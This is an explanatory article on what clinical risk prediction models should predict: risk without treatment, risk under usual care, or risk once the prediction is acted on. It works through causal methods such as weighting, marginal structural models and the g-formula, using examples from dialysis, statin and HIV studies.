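# Choosing what a predictor should predict: risk without treatment, risk under current practice, or risk once the prediction is used

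## Why one patient can have several correct risks

A clinical prediction model is a formula that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, to calculate the probability of a future event, such as a stroke within ten years. Doctors use the result to tell patients what to expect and to decide whom to treat. The second use is common. *Prediction under interventions* (van Geloven, 2024) cites a review of COVID-19 models in which 64% of the papers recommended the model for treatment decisions. But treatment changes the probability of the event, so a risk of 20% has no definite meaning unless we specify what treatment the patient will get. The prediction may itself change that treatment once a doctor has read it.

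A patient's risk depends on the treatment assumed, and there are three main options. The untreated risk is the probability of the event if the patient does not get the treatment in question. The usual-care risk is the probability if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the data used to build the model, without the new prediction. The risk in use is the probability once the doctor and patient have seen the prediction and acted on it. All three can be correct for the same patient on the same day, even if they differ widely. Designers of AI systems that forecast events face the same choice, since people act on those forecasts too.

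Risk under usual care is easily confused with risk without treatment. British doctors use QRISK3, a model of the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, when they decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point out that its developers started from people who were not taking statins and ignored any statins those people began later. The score is therefore a usual-care risk, and if statins work, it is lower than the risk of never taking them. Yet anyone who offers treatment to people with high scores is implicitly reading the score as the risk without treatment, as Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) observe in *Treatment Drop-in*. The two risks differ because of treatment drop-in, which is when people in the data start treatment after the moment of prediction but before the outcome.

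### Potential outcomes and treatment policies

An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate; for a prediction model, it is also called the prediction target. In *Risk-based decision making*, Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023) say that a full definition must specify the population, the moment at which someone will use the model, the treatment options, the outcome with its time horizon, and the predictors. They add that the resulting risk is individualised rather than individual. It describes the group of people who share the patient's predictor values, written x. A further blood test would put the patient in a narrower group and might change the number, but the disagreement over targets remains even when x stays the same.

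The tool for stating the treatment part is the potential outcome. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let a be 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The potential outcome $Y^{a}$ is the outcome the patient would have if someone set the treatment to a. Each patient has two of them, $Y^{a=0}$ and $Y^{a=1}$, and nobody ever sees both. The untreated risk is then

$$P(Y^{a=0}=1 \mid x),$$

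the probability that the event would happen without treatment, among people with characteristics x. This differs from the frequency of the event among people who actually went without treatment. Doctors often leave patients untreated because they look well, whereas the untreated risk covers everyone with characteristics x, including those a doctor would have treated. Estimating it from records therefore takes assumptions about how doctors chose.

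The definition also has to cover treatment over time. Van Geloven asks whether a patient who "decides not to use blood-pressure lowering medication" can start it tomorrow. A five-year target is more informative if it specifies that the patient stays off the medication for all five years. In a similar example from Luijken and colleagues, a woman with a high-risk pregnancy is at the start of labour. Her risk of a bad outcome within 72 hours is different under each of four plans: an immediate caesarean, vaginal delivery with no caesarean later, an attempted vaginal delivery with any later caesarean decided as in usual care, and a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal.

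The last two of those options are treatment policies. A treatment policy, written π, is the rule or habit that decides who gets treatment, and it can depend on things that doctors learn only after the prediction. Writing $Y^{\pi}$ for the outcome when policy π governs treatment, the other two targets are

$$P(Y^{\pi_0}=1 \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y^{\pi_f}=1 \mid x).$$

The usual-care risk is the patient's risk under $\pi_0$, the treatment policy in force when the data arose. The risk in use is the risk under $\pi_f$, the policy followed once people see the prediction f. The notation comes from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, $\pi_f$ means treating whenever the predicted probability exceeds a threshold. In other settings, $\pi_f$ is whatever doctors and patients do with the prediction.

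Never treating anyone is also a policy, so the three targets are the same kind of quantity, each defined under a different treatment policy. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) similarly note that the hypothetical risk would equal the usual-care risk if one could set the start of treatment exactly as the clinicians in the data did.

A patient weighing options may want several of these numbers at once. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a patient's risk if they take statins, if they improve their lifestyle, and if they make no changes. Predicting a separate risk for each option is called prediction under interventions. Some researchers call it counterfactual prediction, but Luijken and colleagues avoid that name because the outcome is in the future, so none of the options is necessarily contrary to fact.

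### One hundred patients who look alike

In an invented example, 100 patients have the same characteristics x at the start, so any model that uses only x gives them all the same predicted risk of death within a year. Soon after the prediction, half of the patients worsen and half stay stable, and their doctors can see who has worsened. Treatment halves the risk of death in both groups.

| Course after the prediction | Patients | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Share treated in usual care |
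|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsen | 50 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Stay stable | 50 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Without treatment, 30 of the patients who worsen and 10 of those who stay stable die, so the untreated risk is 40%. If all 100 patients get the treatment, 15 of those who worsen and 5 of those who stay stable die, so the risk is 20%.

Usual care mixes the two. Doctors treat 40 of the patients who worsen, and 12 of them die; they leave 10 untreated, and 6 die. Among the stable patients they treat 10, of whom 1 dies, and leave 40, of whom 8 die. The total is 27 deaths, so the usual-care risk is 27%. In symbols, with z for what doctors learn after the prediction,

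$$P(Y^{\pi_0}=1\mid x)=\sum_{z} P(z\mid x)\sum_{a}\pi_0(a\mid x,z)\,P(Y^{a}=1\mid x,z).$$

The formula first averages the risks with and without treatment separately for patients who worsen and patients who stay stable, weighting each risk by how often the policy assigns that option. It then averages the two results over the whole group. The formula relies on the example's simplifying assumption that, within each of these two groups, the patients doctors treat and those they don't would have the same risk if treated alike.

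A manager who wants to know how many deaths to expect if practice stays as it is needs the 27%. A doctor deciding whether to treat such a patient needs the 40% and the 20%, and cannot work out either from the 27% alone.

The 27% depends on which patients the doctors treat as well as how many. Suppose another hospital treats half of each group. It treats 50 patients, as many as the first hospital, but 30 of its 100 patients die instead of 27, because fewer of the people who gain most from treatment receive it. Van Geloven and colleagues' condition for using a usual-care risk in a new place is that a similar share of people with the same predictor values start treatment. The second hospital meets that condition and still has a different risk. The share has to match separately among the patients who worsen and among those who stay stable, two groups the model cannot distinguish.

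### From prognosis to prediction targets

The idea that a prognosis depends on what people will do is older than the formulas. Hilden and Habbema (1987), in *Prognosis in medicine*, divided prognosis into patient data, medical intervention, outcome, utilities (how good or bad each outcome would be) and probabilities. They wrote that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action", or from how the patient responds to hearing it. They regretted that the usual decision-theoretic approach left out the patient's response. They added that doctors sometimes have reason to withhold information and that patients know this, which makes counselling prone to conflict.

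A patient's risk depends on the treatment that doctors have in mind and, separately, on the reaction to the forecast. The framework that statisticians now use for prediction targets came from drug trials and deals mainly with the dependence on treatment.

In a trial, some patients stop taking the drug, add another one or die before researchers can measure the outcome. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) calls these intercurrent events and sets out five strategies for handling them. It comes from ICH, an international council that writes common guidelines for medicines, which drug regulators then adopt. Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers use the outcome whether or not the intercurrent event happened. Under a hypothetical strategy, they ask what the outcome would have been if the event had not happened. A composite strategy counts the event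 as part of the outcome, so stopping a drug because of side effects could count as a treatment failure. A while on treatment strategy uses only what happens before the event. A principal stratum strategy restricts the question to a particular kind of patient, such as those who would be able to tolerate the drug.

For the hypothetical strategy, ICH warns that the words "if the patient does not take additional medication" are ambiguous, because the medication might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. Someone who does not need treatment has better prospects than someone who needs it and cannot get it. The warning applies equally to untreated risk, which is the risk if no patient received the treatment, whether or not they needed it.

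In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues adapted four of the five strategies from trials to prediction. They had to restate them because a trial estimand compares treatments, while a prediction target is a single risk for a person with given characteristics. They left out the principal stratum strategy because it refers to a counterfactual subpopulation with no immediate analogue in prediction. A doctor cannot tell whether a new patient belongs to that subpopulation.

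To show how far the remaining four can differ, they used data from the Netherlands Cooperative Study on the Adequacy of Dialysis, which enrolled adults starting dialysis between 1997 and 2007. The models predicted death from age and type of dialysis, and the treatment was a kidney transplant. Excluding six patients whose age was missing left 2,045. The original study stopped following patients at transplant, so they found later deaths through the Dutch registry of renal replacement therapy, up to February 2015. Over a median follow-up of 5.1 years, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant.

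The results below are for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood outside the body. T is the time of death, V the time of the transplant and t the ten-year horizon. v = ∞ means the patient never receives a transplant.

| Name in van Geloven and colleagues | Question | Formula | Ten-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Death if nobody received a transplant | $P(T^{v=\infty}\le t\mid x)$ | 59–62% |
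| Ignore treatment | Death, with transplants allocated as in recent years | $P(T\le t\mid x)$ | about 43% |
| While untreated | Death before any transplant | $P(T\le t,\ T<V\mid x)$ | about 34% |
| Composite | Death or transplant, whichever comes first | $P(\min(T,V)\le t\mid x)$ | about 95% |

The figures roughly agree, although they come from separately fitted models. If 95% of patients die or receive a transplant within ten years and 34% die first, about 61% get a transplant. Total deaths are 43%, so about 9% of all patients die after a transplant. Having transplants available lowers the estimated risk of death from around 60% to 43%. This reduction is smaller at age 70 because fewer patients receive a kidney.

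These numbers illustrate a method and are not fit for counselling real patients, as van Geloven and colleagues say. They left out uncertainty intervals, and the spread from 59% to 62% shows only how much the results of four methods for estimating the same quantity differed. All four could be wrong if doctors chose transplant recipients for reasons missing from the data.

Two of the four targets already appeared with the 100 patients. "Hypothetical" is the untreated risk, and "ignore treatment" is the usual-care risk. The other two keep the old treatment policy but change the event being predicted, either by counting a transplant as an end point or by disregarding deaths that follow one. They are useful where treatment is scarce, for instance to a patient on a waiting list, but they do not add another option for which treatment policy a forecast should assume.

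A model can also use different strategies for different treatments. Van Geloven and colleagues would count most treatments as usual care and apply the hypothetical strategy only to the one under discussion, such as statins. "Untreated" then means without that treatment, so a patient with an untreated risk of 40% may still be getting a lot of other care. Van Geloven and colleagues add that the numerical differences between strategies shrink when few patients get the treatment or when it has little effect.

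Developers often choose which risk to predict without noticing. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a review that found 16 models for time to death on dialysis. The developers of five stopped counting a patient's time at transplantation, which implicitly aims at the risk without a transplant, and none of them explained how this affected what the prediction meant. Three models included deaths after a transplant. Three excluded patients who later received one, which makes the predictions hard to apply to new patients, because nobody knows at the start who will receive a transplant. The developers of the other five did not report how they handled transplants.

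### When the forecast changes the treatment

The four targets do not include the risk in use, and none of the formulas in the table contains the forecast. Van Geloven and colleagues do discuss the "prediction paradox", in which predictions change treatment decisions and the changed decisions make the predictions wrong. They give this as a reason to base decisions about a treatment on the untreated risk rather than on any of the other three targets. They also allow that one could target hypothetical scenarios other than "no treatment".

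This third target is harder to pin down because it depends on how people respond to the prediction. Suppose the doctors treating the 100 patients learn that the risk is 40%. If they carry on as before, 27 patients die. If they are alarmed and treat everyone, 20 die. If they decide that these patients are too ill to benefit and save the treatment for others, 40 die. We can't tell from the table which will happen, so the risk in use could be anything from 20% to 40%. Even that range assumes that the forecast affects outcomes only through this treatment. The patient's own reaction, which Hilden and Habbema complained that others ignored, could move the risk outside it.

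How doctors respond to a forecast can also depend on the risk it gives. Doctors who would keep their practice the same after hearing 27% might change it after hearing 40%. The group's risk then depends on the forecast announced, and the function that maps each forecast to the resulting risk is called the reaction function.

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it come true, and self-defeating if acting on it makes it false. If doctors hear 40% and withhold treatment, the prediction comes true and 13 more patients die than under usual care. If they instead treat everyone, the prediction turns out wrong and 7 fewer patients die than under usual care. A self-fulfilling prediction can also be beneficial. If the doctors hear 20%, the risk with treatment, conclude that the treatment works well and give it to everyone, then 20 patients die, as predicted, which is again 7 fewer than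 under usual care.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" in a narrower, technical sense. They call a model self-fulfilling if its area under the ROC curve (AUC) stays the same or rises after doctors begin to use it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Their definition therefore concerns whether the model still ranks patients as well as before, whereas the everyday sense concerns whether the forecast event comes about. It suits their setting, in which a model sorts patients into two groups and doctors treat one group. It is no help with 100 patients who all receive the same prediction, because the AUC is then one half whatever happens to them.

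Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues formally define a model as calibrated if, for every probability α that it gives, the event happens to a fraction α of the people who receive that prediction. This is a modest requirement, since a forecast of 27% for all 100 patients is calibrated under usual care even though the risk is 36% for those who worsen and 18% for those who stay stable.

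Calibration always refers to outcomes under a particular policy. The forecast of 27% is calibrated under $\pi_0$, and 40% would be calibrated if nobody got the treatment. Suppose a hospital starts showing doctors the untreated risk of 40% and they respond by treating everyone. At the end of the year, an auditor counts 20 deaths among the 100 patients and records that the model overstated the risk by a factor of two. The auditor is right about the risk once the prediction is in use, but 40% was still the correct estimate of the untreated risk.

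## The case for predicting risk without treatment

Researchers who want models to predict untreated risk start from the doctor's decision about whether to treat. The doctor has to compare the patient's possible futures, including one without treatment.

In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) write that a patient and doctor would ideally know both the patient's risk with treatment and the risk without it. The difference between these "potential risks" is the effect of the treatment. Knowing both risks is more informative than knowing only the difference, since a patient may decide differently when treatment lowers the risk from 40% to 20% than when it lowers it from 90% to 70%. Sometimes one of the two risks is enough to make the decision. If the risk without treatment is very low, treatment may be unnecessary however well it works, because there is little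 risk to reduce. If the risk is high even with treatment, the patient may reasonably decline it.

The untreated risk is also more stable when practice changes. In the invented example, the usual-care risk differed between the two hospitals because the doctors treated different people, but the untreated risk was 40% in both. A new guideline, a drug shortage or the introduction of the prediction model itself would change how many of these patients die, but not how many would die without treatment. For this reason, van Geloven and colleagues argued in 2020 that the untreated risk carries over readily to new patients once someone has managed to estimate it.

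*Counterfactual prediction is not only for causal inference* (Dickerman and Hernán, 2020) gives an example. As Sperrin and colleagues recount it, developers build a model in a place where people with severe heart failure are likely to receive a transplant, which lowers their risk of death. The model then performs poorly where few donor hearts are available. A model that gave separate risks with and without a transplant could serve both places.

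Changes in treatment don't alter the untreated risk, but other changes can. The untreated risk will differ if patients with the same recorded characteristics are frailer in a new hospital, or if the disease itself becomes milder.

### Why untreated patients give the wrong answer

The death rate among untreated patients can underestimate the risk without treatment. In the first hospital, doctors left 50 of the 100 patients untreated, and 14 of them died, a rate of 28%. The risk without treatment for all 100 patients is 40%. The untreated group's rate is lower because doctors treated most of the patients who worsened, so only 10 of the 50 untreated patients had worsened, compared with 50 of the full 100.

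The death rate among treated patients, by contrast, overstates the risk with treatment. Of the 50 who got the treatment, 13 died, or 26%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that treatment lowers the risk from 28% to 26%, when it halves the risk from 40% to 20%.

Inverse probability weighting corrects this. The analyst estimates each patient's chance of being left untreated, given what the doctors knew, and weights each untreated patient by one divided by that chance.

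| Untreated patients | Number | Deaths | Chance of being untreated | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsened | 10 | 6 | 20% | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Stayed stable | 40 | 8 | 80% | 1.25 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | | | 100 | 40 |

Each untreated patient who worsened stands in for four similar patients who got the treatment. The weighted group has the same mix of patients as the original 100, and 40 of its 100 members die. The same calculation on the treated patients gives a 20% death rate.

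Developers of prediction models usually take a simpler approach, often including treatment as a predictor, which invites users to switch it on and off. Van Geloven, Keogh and their co-authors tried this with PREDICT, a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease based on the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. Their example is a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood pressure medication, and has a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg and a ratio of total to HDL cholesterol of 3.5. PREDICT estimates her risk at 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%.

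The lower figure does not show that she would be safer without her tablets. People who take blood-pressure medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their cardiovascular risk, and PREDICT does not include that history. The medication entry therefore acts partly as a sign of past illness. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment is also a cause of the outcome. The 15% may be a good prediction for people who take the medication, and the 11% for people who don't, but neither is an estimate of what would happen to this woman if she stopped.

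A second option is to develop the model only on people who do not take the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues say that a version of PREDICT restricted in this way would again give the same woman a risk of about 11%, for the same reason. Also excluding everyone who starts the treatment later adds another error, immortal time bias. Someone who has a heart attack in the first year has had little time to start treatment, so the group that never took it includes a disproportionate share of early heart attacks.

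Restricting the data to treated patients is no better. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 observational studies in the review used only patients who had received this treatment. In 11, the stated primary aim was to inform decisions about whether to start it, although the data included no patients for whom doctors had decided against it.

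Adding predictors can worsen the problem if the treatment affects them. An analysis of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom found a lower hazard of death from COVID-19 among smokers, after adjusting for factors including respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the adjustment may have removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The analysts warned against interpreting the result causally. Policymakers initially did so anyway, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies, according to van Geloven and colleagues.

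A third choice is to leave treatment out of the analysis, as QRISK3's developers did with statins started later, but this gives the risk under usual care, not the risk without treatment.

### What must be true for the correction to work

The weighting recovered 40% because the example met the three conditions that van Geloven and colleagues list as requirements for estimating an untreated risk. Researchers need the same conditions to estimate a treatment's effect from records.

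The hardest to meet is usually exchangeability, the assumption that, given what was measured, treated and untreated people had the same prospects. With A for the treatment a patient actually received, it reads

$$Y^{a}\perp A \mid x,z,$$

which means that among patients with the same x and z, knowing who got the treatment tells us nothing more about how they would have fared with it or without it. In the example, z is whether the patient worsened. Suppose the hospital had never recorded that. An analyst would see 100 identical patients, half of them treated, and would give each untreated patient a weight of 2. The result would be 28%, and nothing in the data would reveal the missing 12 points.

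Analysts need z to correct for the doctors' choices and so achieve exchangeability, but the finished model does not need to include z. The model can use only x, because z is unknown when the doctor makes the prediction. In 2025, van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommended choosing the predictors separately from the variables needed to deal with confounding.

Consistency requires that if a patient received treatment $a$, the observed outcome $Y$ equals the potential outcome $Y^{a}$, the outcome the patient would have under $a$. For risk without treatment, this means that patients who go untreated would have the same risk if the treatment did not exist. The condition fails if people take better care of themselves when they learn that no treatment exists. It also becomes doubtful when one name covers several treatments, as with the HIV drugs discussed below.

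Positivity requires that patients of every kind sometimes get the treatment and sometimes don't. If the first hospital had treated all 50 patients who worsened, developers could not use its records to estimate such patients' risk without treatment, and the weight would be one divided by zero. It would be less of a problem if doctors had left every stable patient untreated, because developers could still estimate those patients' untreated risk, though not their risk with treatment. If all patients with some characteristic start treatment within a year, the records contain no information about their untreated risk after that year, and developers may have to use a shorter prediction horizon.

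In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, which ensures exchangeability at the start. According to the 2025 article, trials are the only setting in which ordinary predictive methods may give valid risks under each option. But trials tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patients. Participants also stop their treatment or drop out, for reasons that may relate to their health, so a trial does not automatically give the risk if a patient were to take a drug for five years. Most developers therefore work with records and must argue that the three conditions hold.

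### Treatment that starts years later

The 100 patients faced a single treatment decision soon after the prediction, but over ten years doctors make many. They may start a statin when a patient's cholesterol rises, and the statin then lowers the cholesterol that they measure next. This is called treatment-confounder feedback, and ordinary regression can't handle it. If an analyst leaves out the later cholesterol values, the model doesn't correct for the doctors' reasons for treating. If the analyst adds them as predictors, the statin's estimated effect leaves out any benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* that the second model would also be unusable in practice, since nobody knows a patient's future cholesterol on the day of the prediction.

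One way around the problem starts with censoring patients when they begin treatment, which means the analyst ignores their follow-up from then on. Censoring alone gives the right answer only if doctors based their treatment decisions solely on facts that were known at the outset and are included in the model. Van Geloven and colleagues call this assumption strong and often implausible. Analysts cannot test it with the data, and only the people who made the decisions can confirm it.

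Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, describe the repair. Patients who remain untreated get weights that make up for similar patients who have left. At time t, the weight of a patient who is still untreated is

$$w(t)=\prod_{k\le t}\frac{1}{P(A_k=0\mid \text{untreated so far},\,\bar X_k)},$$

where $A_k$ is treatment at visit k and $\bar X_k$ is everything measured up to that visit. A patient with a 90% chance of staying untreated at each of three visits ends up with a weight of about 1.4. A patient whose cholesterol has climbed, and who had only a 50% chance each time, gets a weight of 8. Very large weights are a warning that the estimate depends on a few unusual people.

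Censoring throws away everything that happens after treatment begins. A marginal structural model keeps it. This is a model for the potential outcomes under different treatment histories, which the analyst fits to a reweighted population. Sperrin and colleagues use what are called stabilised weights,

$$sw=\prod_{k=0}^{K}\frac{P(A_k=a_k\mid \bar A_{k-1},X_0)}{P(A_k=a_k\mid \bar A_{k-1},\bar X_k)}.$$

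The numerator is the chance of the treatment the patient actually received, given earlier treatment and the starting characteristics $X_0$. The denominator is the same chance given all later measurements as well. In the example, an untreated patient who worsened gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and an untreated stable patient gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. These weights turn the 50 untreated patients into a group of the same size, with 25 who worsened and 25 who were stable. In this group, 20 of the 50 die, so the risk is again 40%.

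Sperrin and colleagues then fit a regression with the starting characteristics and treatment at every visit as predictors. In a simple form without interactions,

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1\mid X_0,\bar A)=\beta_0+\beta_X X_0+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\beta_k A_k.$$

Setting every $A_k$ to 0 gives the risk if the patient never takes the treatment, and setting them all to 1 gives the risk if the patient starts now and continues. To use the extra data, the analyst must describe the effect of treatment correctly. In the dialysis study, for instance, the effect of a transplant seemed to change over time, so van Geloven and colleagues let it differ before three years, between three and eight years, and after eight years.

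The g-formula takes a different route. It leaves the patients' weights alone and calculates the outcome under a chosen treatment plan from the parts of the process. For the 100 patients, the risk of death among those who worsened and went untreated was 6 in 10, and among those who stayed stable and went untreated it was 8 in 40. Half of all patients worsen, so the untreated risk is

$$0.5\times\tfrac{6}{10}+0.5\times\tfrac{8}{40}=0.40.$$

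With many visits, analysts usually do this averaging by simulation. They first estimate how each measurement and the risk of death depend on past measurements and treatment. Then they start from the real patients, impose a treatment plan, and simulate each patient's course one visit at a time. The proportion of simulated patients who die is the estimated risk under that plan. This method requires a good model of how the illness develops, while weighting requires one of how doctors choose treatment. Both methods assume exchangeability, consistency and positivity.

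### Statins begun during follow-up

Two large studies of statins in England give quite different impressions of how much these corrections matter in practice.

In the 2018 paper, Sperrin and colleagues distinguish five targets for a model: the risk (1) whatever happens with treatment, (2) if the patient does not start treatment now but may start later, (3) if the patient never starts, (4) if the patient starts now and may or may not continue, and (5) if the patient starts now and continues. They write that most existing models estimate the first or the second. The second can falsely reassure people, since the risk may be low only because some patients started treatment shortly after the prediction. Sperrin and colleagues consider the third, the risk if the patient never starts, the one that matters for the decision.

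The first comparison of methods used a simulation with two time points, one risk factor and a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome at each time point. In the observational versions, simulated doctors were more likely to treat people with higher values of the risk factor, and only the marginal structural model gave unbiased estimates of untreated risk. In one setting, half of the patients were on treatment at each time point, and the rule was to treat anyone whose untreated risk exceeded 40%. Under that rule, 29.2% of patients qualified for treatment using the marginal structural model, compared with 14.9% using a model developed on people untreated at the start and 2.9% using a model that ignored treatment. The analysts had data on everything that influenced treatment, so the simulation shows how the method performs when exchangeability holds.

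The real example used the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of British primary care records. It included 2,974,812 people in England aged 25 to 84 who had no cardiovascular disease and had never received a statin. During up to ten years of follow-up, 170,249 of them (5.7%) started a statin. The researchers compared a standard model that ignored these later statins with a marginal structural model that used yearly updates of each person's risk factors. If treatment were recommended above a ten-year risk of 10%, 22.6% of people would qualify under the standard model and 26.2% under the marginal structural model.

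Statins may not explain this whole difference. The fitted coefficient for statin use was −0.10, which corresponds to odds about 10% lower, while trials have found a reduction in risk of about 25%. Confounding probably remained after weighting, and the researchers did not account for people who stopped taking their statins, which would dilute the effect. An effect that small, in 6% of people, could not by itself push an extra 3.6% of the population over the threshold. Unlike the standard model, the marginal structural model also used weights to correct for people who left the database early.

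In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) took the effect of statins from meta-analyses of trials instead of estimating it from the records. They fixed it in the model as a 25% reduction in a person's hazard of disease from the day of the first prescription. Their data came from the same database, linked to hospital and death records, and covered 1,678,727 people aged 40 to 85 between 2004 and 2017. Over a median of 8.9 years, 237,806 people started statins and 103,163 developed cardiovascular disease. The team developed separate models for each sex at every age in that range, using two thirds of the medical practices, and tested them on the rest.

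The untreated risks were slightly higher than the standard ones. The average ten-year risk rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for men of 65 and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women of 65. The share of people above the 10% threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1% among men and from 33.5% to 34.8% among women. The correction was largest for people in their sixties, who are the most likely to start a statin, but most of them were already above the threshold because of their age. Every man over 69 exceeded 10% in both versions. Xu and colleagues concluded that correcting for statins had little effect on who would get treatment under current British guidelines. They expected a larger effect in populations where more people start statins or where the risk is higher, such as people with diabetes.

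Borrowing the effect from trials removes the need for exchangeability and positivity in the records. But Sperrin and colleagues note in their 2021 commentary on the study that this approach assumes the trial result applies to the general population and ignores the uncertainty in that result. Xu and colleagues also applied the same 25% reduction to everyone, including people who may have stopped taking the tablets, and they suspect the true average reduction was smaller. If so, even the modest differences they found are too large. Sperrin and colleagues recommend running both kinds of analysis side by side.

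The two studies support the argument's reasoning more than its practical importance. Ignoring later treatment understates the untreated risk, but Xu and colleagues show that this error can leave most decisions about statins unchanged. The choice of target mattered far more in the dialysis study, because transplants work well and many of the younger patients received one.

### From one untreated risk to a risk for each option

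Keogh and van Geloven observe that early work in this field targeted only untreated risk. They extended it to the risk if a patient starts treatment now and stays on it, and applied both risks to allocating donor livers. They think fixed treatment plans such as these two are probably the most relevant for individual decisions. The 2025 article, which both co-wrote, goes further and recommends that developers estimate the risk under each option the doctor and patient are considering.

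Luijken and colleagues take up decisions that people make more than once. A woman in labour and her doctors, for example, reconsider a caesarean repeatedly as new measurements arrive. At each decision time k, the target becomes

$$P\!\left(Y^{\underline a_k}_{h_k}=1 \mid \bar X_k,\;Y_k=0,\;\bar A_{k-1}\right).$$

This is the probability that someone with measurements $\bar X_k$ and past treatment $\bar A_{k-1}$, who has not yet had the outcome, will have it by the horizon $h_k$ if treatment follows the plan $\underline a_k$ from now on. The plan can be fixed or can depend on later measurements. The right plan depends partly on how often the doctor will return to the model. It may make sense to ask what happens if the team waits until the next prediction when that is an hour away, but holding treatment constant until the next visit is a much stronger assumption when the visit is five years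 away.

Luijken and colleagues explain why showing the risks may be more useful than having a computer recommend the best sequence of treatments. Choosing the best sequence requires deciding how bad each outcome is, and patients and professionals disagree about that and change their minds. Showing the risks lets them weigh the outcomes themselves. A recommended sequence also achieves its expected result only if everyone follows it at every later step, which clinicians may be reluctant to do.

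In *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies*, Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022) compared several treatment plans for people with HIV. They studied 6,707 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, 98% of them men, who had weakened immune systems but had never had AIDS or taken antiretroviral drugs. They measured immune strength by the number of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, per microlitre of blood. Over five years, 994 of the patients died.

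The team first developed an ordinary model of five-year mortality, which was well calibrated on patients held back for testing. They then used the g-formula to simulate the same patients under three plans: everybody starts treatment within three months, patients start when they develop AIDS or their CD4 count falls below 350, or nobody ever starts. The ordinary model still ranked patients about as well as before, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.73. But the risks it predicted were too high under the two treatment plans and too low under the plan without treatment. New models, one for each plan, were well calibrated on the patients simulated under that plan.

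For a patient with average age, CD4 count and viral load on the model's scales, no hepatitis C and no HIV diagnosis in the past year, the published coefficients imply these five-year risks of death under each plan.

| Treatment plan | Five-year risk of death |
|---|---|
| As in the data (ordinary model) | 18% |
| Start immediately | 13% |
| Start at AIDS or a CD4 count below 350 | 14% |
| Never start | 31% |

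Dickerman and colleagues built the models as an illustration, not for clinical use. To check the simulation, they also ran it with treatment as it had actually happened, and the ordinary model performed about as well there as in the real data. This supports the simulation for the observed mix of treatment, but it cannot confirm the predictions for treatment plans that nobody followed. "Treatment" in the study also means the drugs available at the time, and a later drug with a different effect would make the predictions wrong.

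Their purpose differs somewhat from van Geloven's. They want predictions to remain accurate after practice changes. They say the ideal remedy is to collect new data and retrain the model, but for a five-year outcome that takes at least five years, so they offer their method for use in the meantime.

Repeated visits can lead a model to count a drug's benefit twice, a problem Sperrin and colleagues address in their 2026 paper. Suppose a patient with a blood pressure of 140 has an untreated ten-year risk of 20%, and a drug lowers that risk by a fifth, entirely by reducing blood pressure to 130. With the drug's effect fixed in the model, the doctor correctly tells the patient that the risk on treatment is 16%. After the patient starts the drug, the doctor enters both the drug and the new pressure of 130 at the next visit. The model then subtracts the benefit twice and gives 12.8%, although the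 patient's risk is still 16%.

The first of their three solutions is to keep using the blood pressure measured before the drug, so the patient is still treated as having a blood pressure of 140 and taking medication. This works for one or two drugs but becomes impractical when many treatments affect many measurements. It also doesn't help with diet or exercise, which routine records rarely contain.

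The second solution describes each intervention by what it does to risk factors such as blood pressure. The model then needs only the causal effect of each risk factor, and a user can enter any intervention whose effects on those factors are known. This assumes that a ten-point drop in a patient's blood pressure lowers risk by the same amount whether it comes from a drug or from exercise. It also assumes that the diagram of what causes what is correct, with no important pathway missing, and that the risk factors don't interact.

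Fixing effects at their causal values makes the predictions less accurate, for the reason that PREDICT illustrates. Taking blood-pressure medication lowers a person's risk, but it is also a sign of higher risk, and an ordinary model profits from the sign. The third solution, the Two-Component Model, keeps both roles and separates them. An ordinary predictive model b gives the risk at the first visit, where current medication can count as a sign of illness. A causal part then handles every change from that point on. In its simplest form, on a log-odds or log-hazard scale, the prediction at visit k is

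$$b(m_0,z_k)+\beta^{\top}(m_k-m_0),$$

where $m_0$ and $m_k$ are the modifiable risk factors at the first visit and now, $z_k$ stands for things like age that no intervention can change, and β contains the causal effects.

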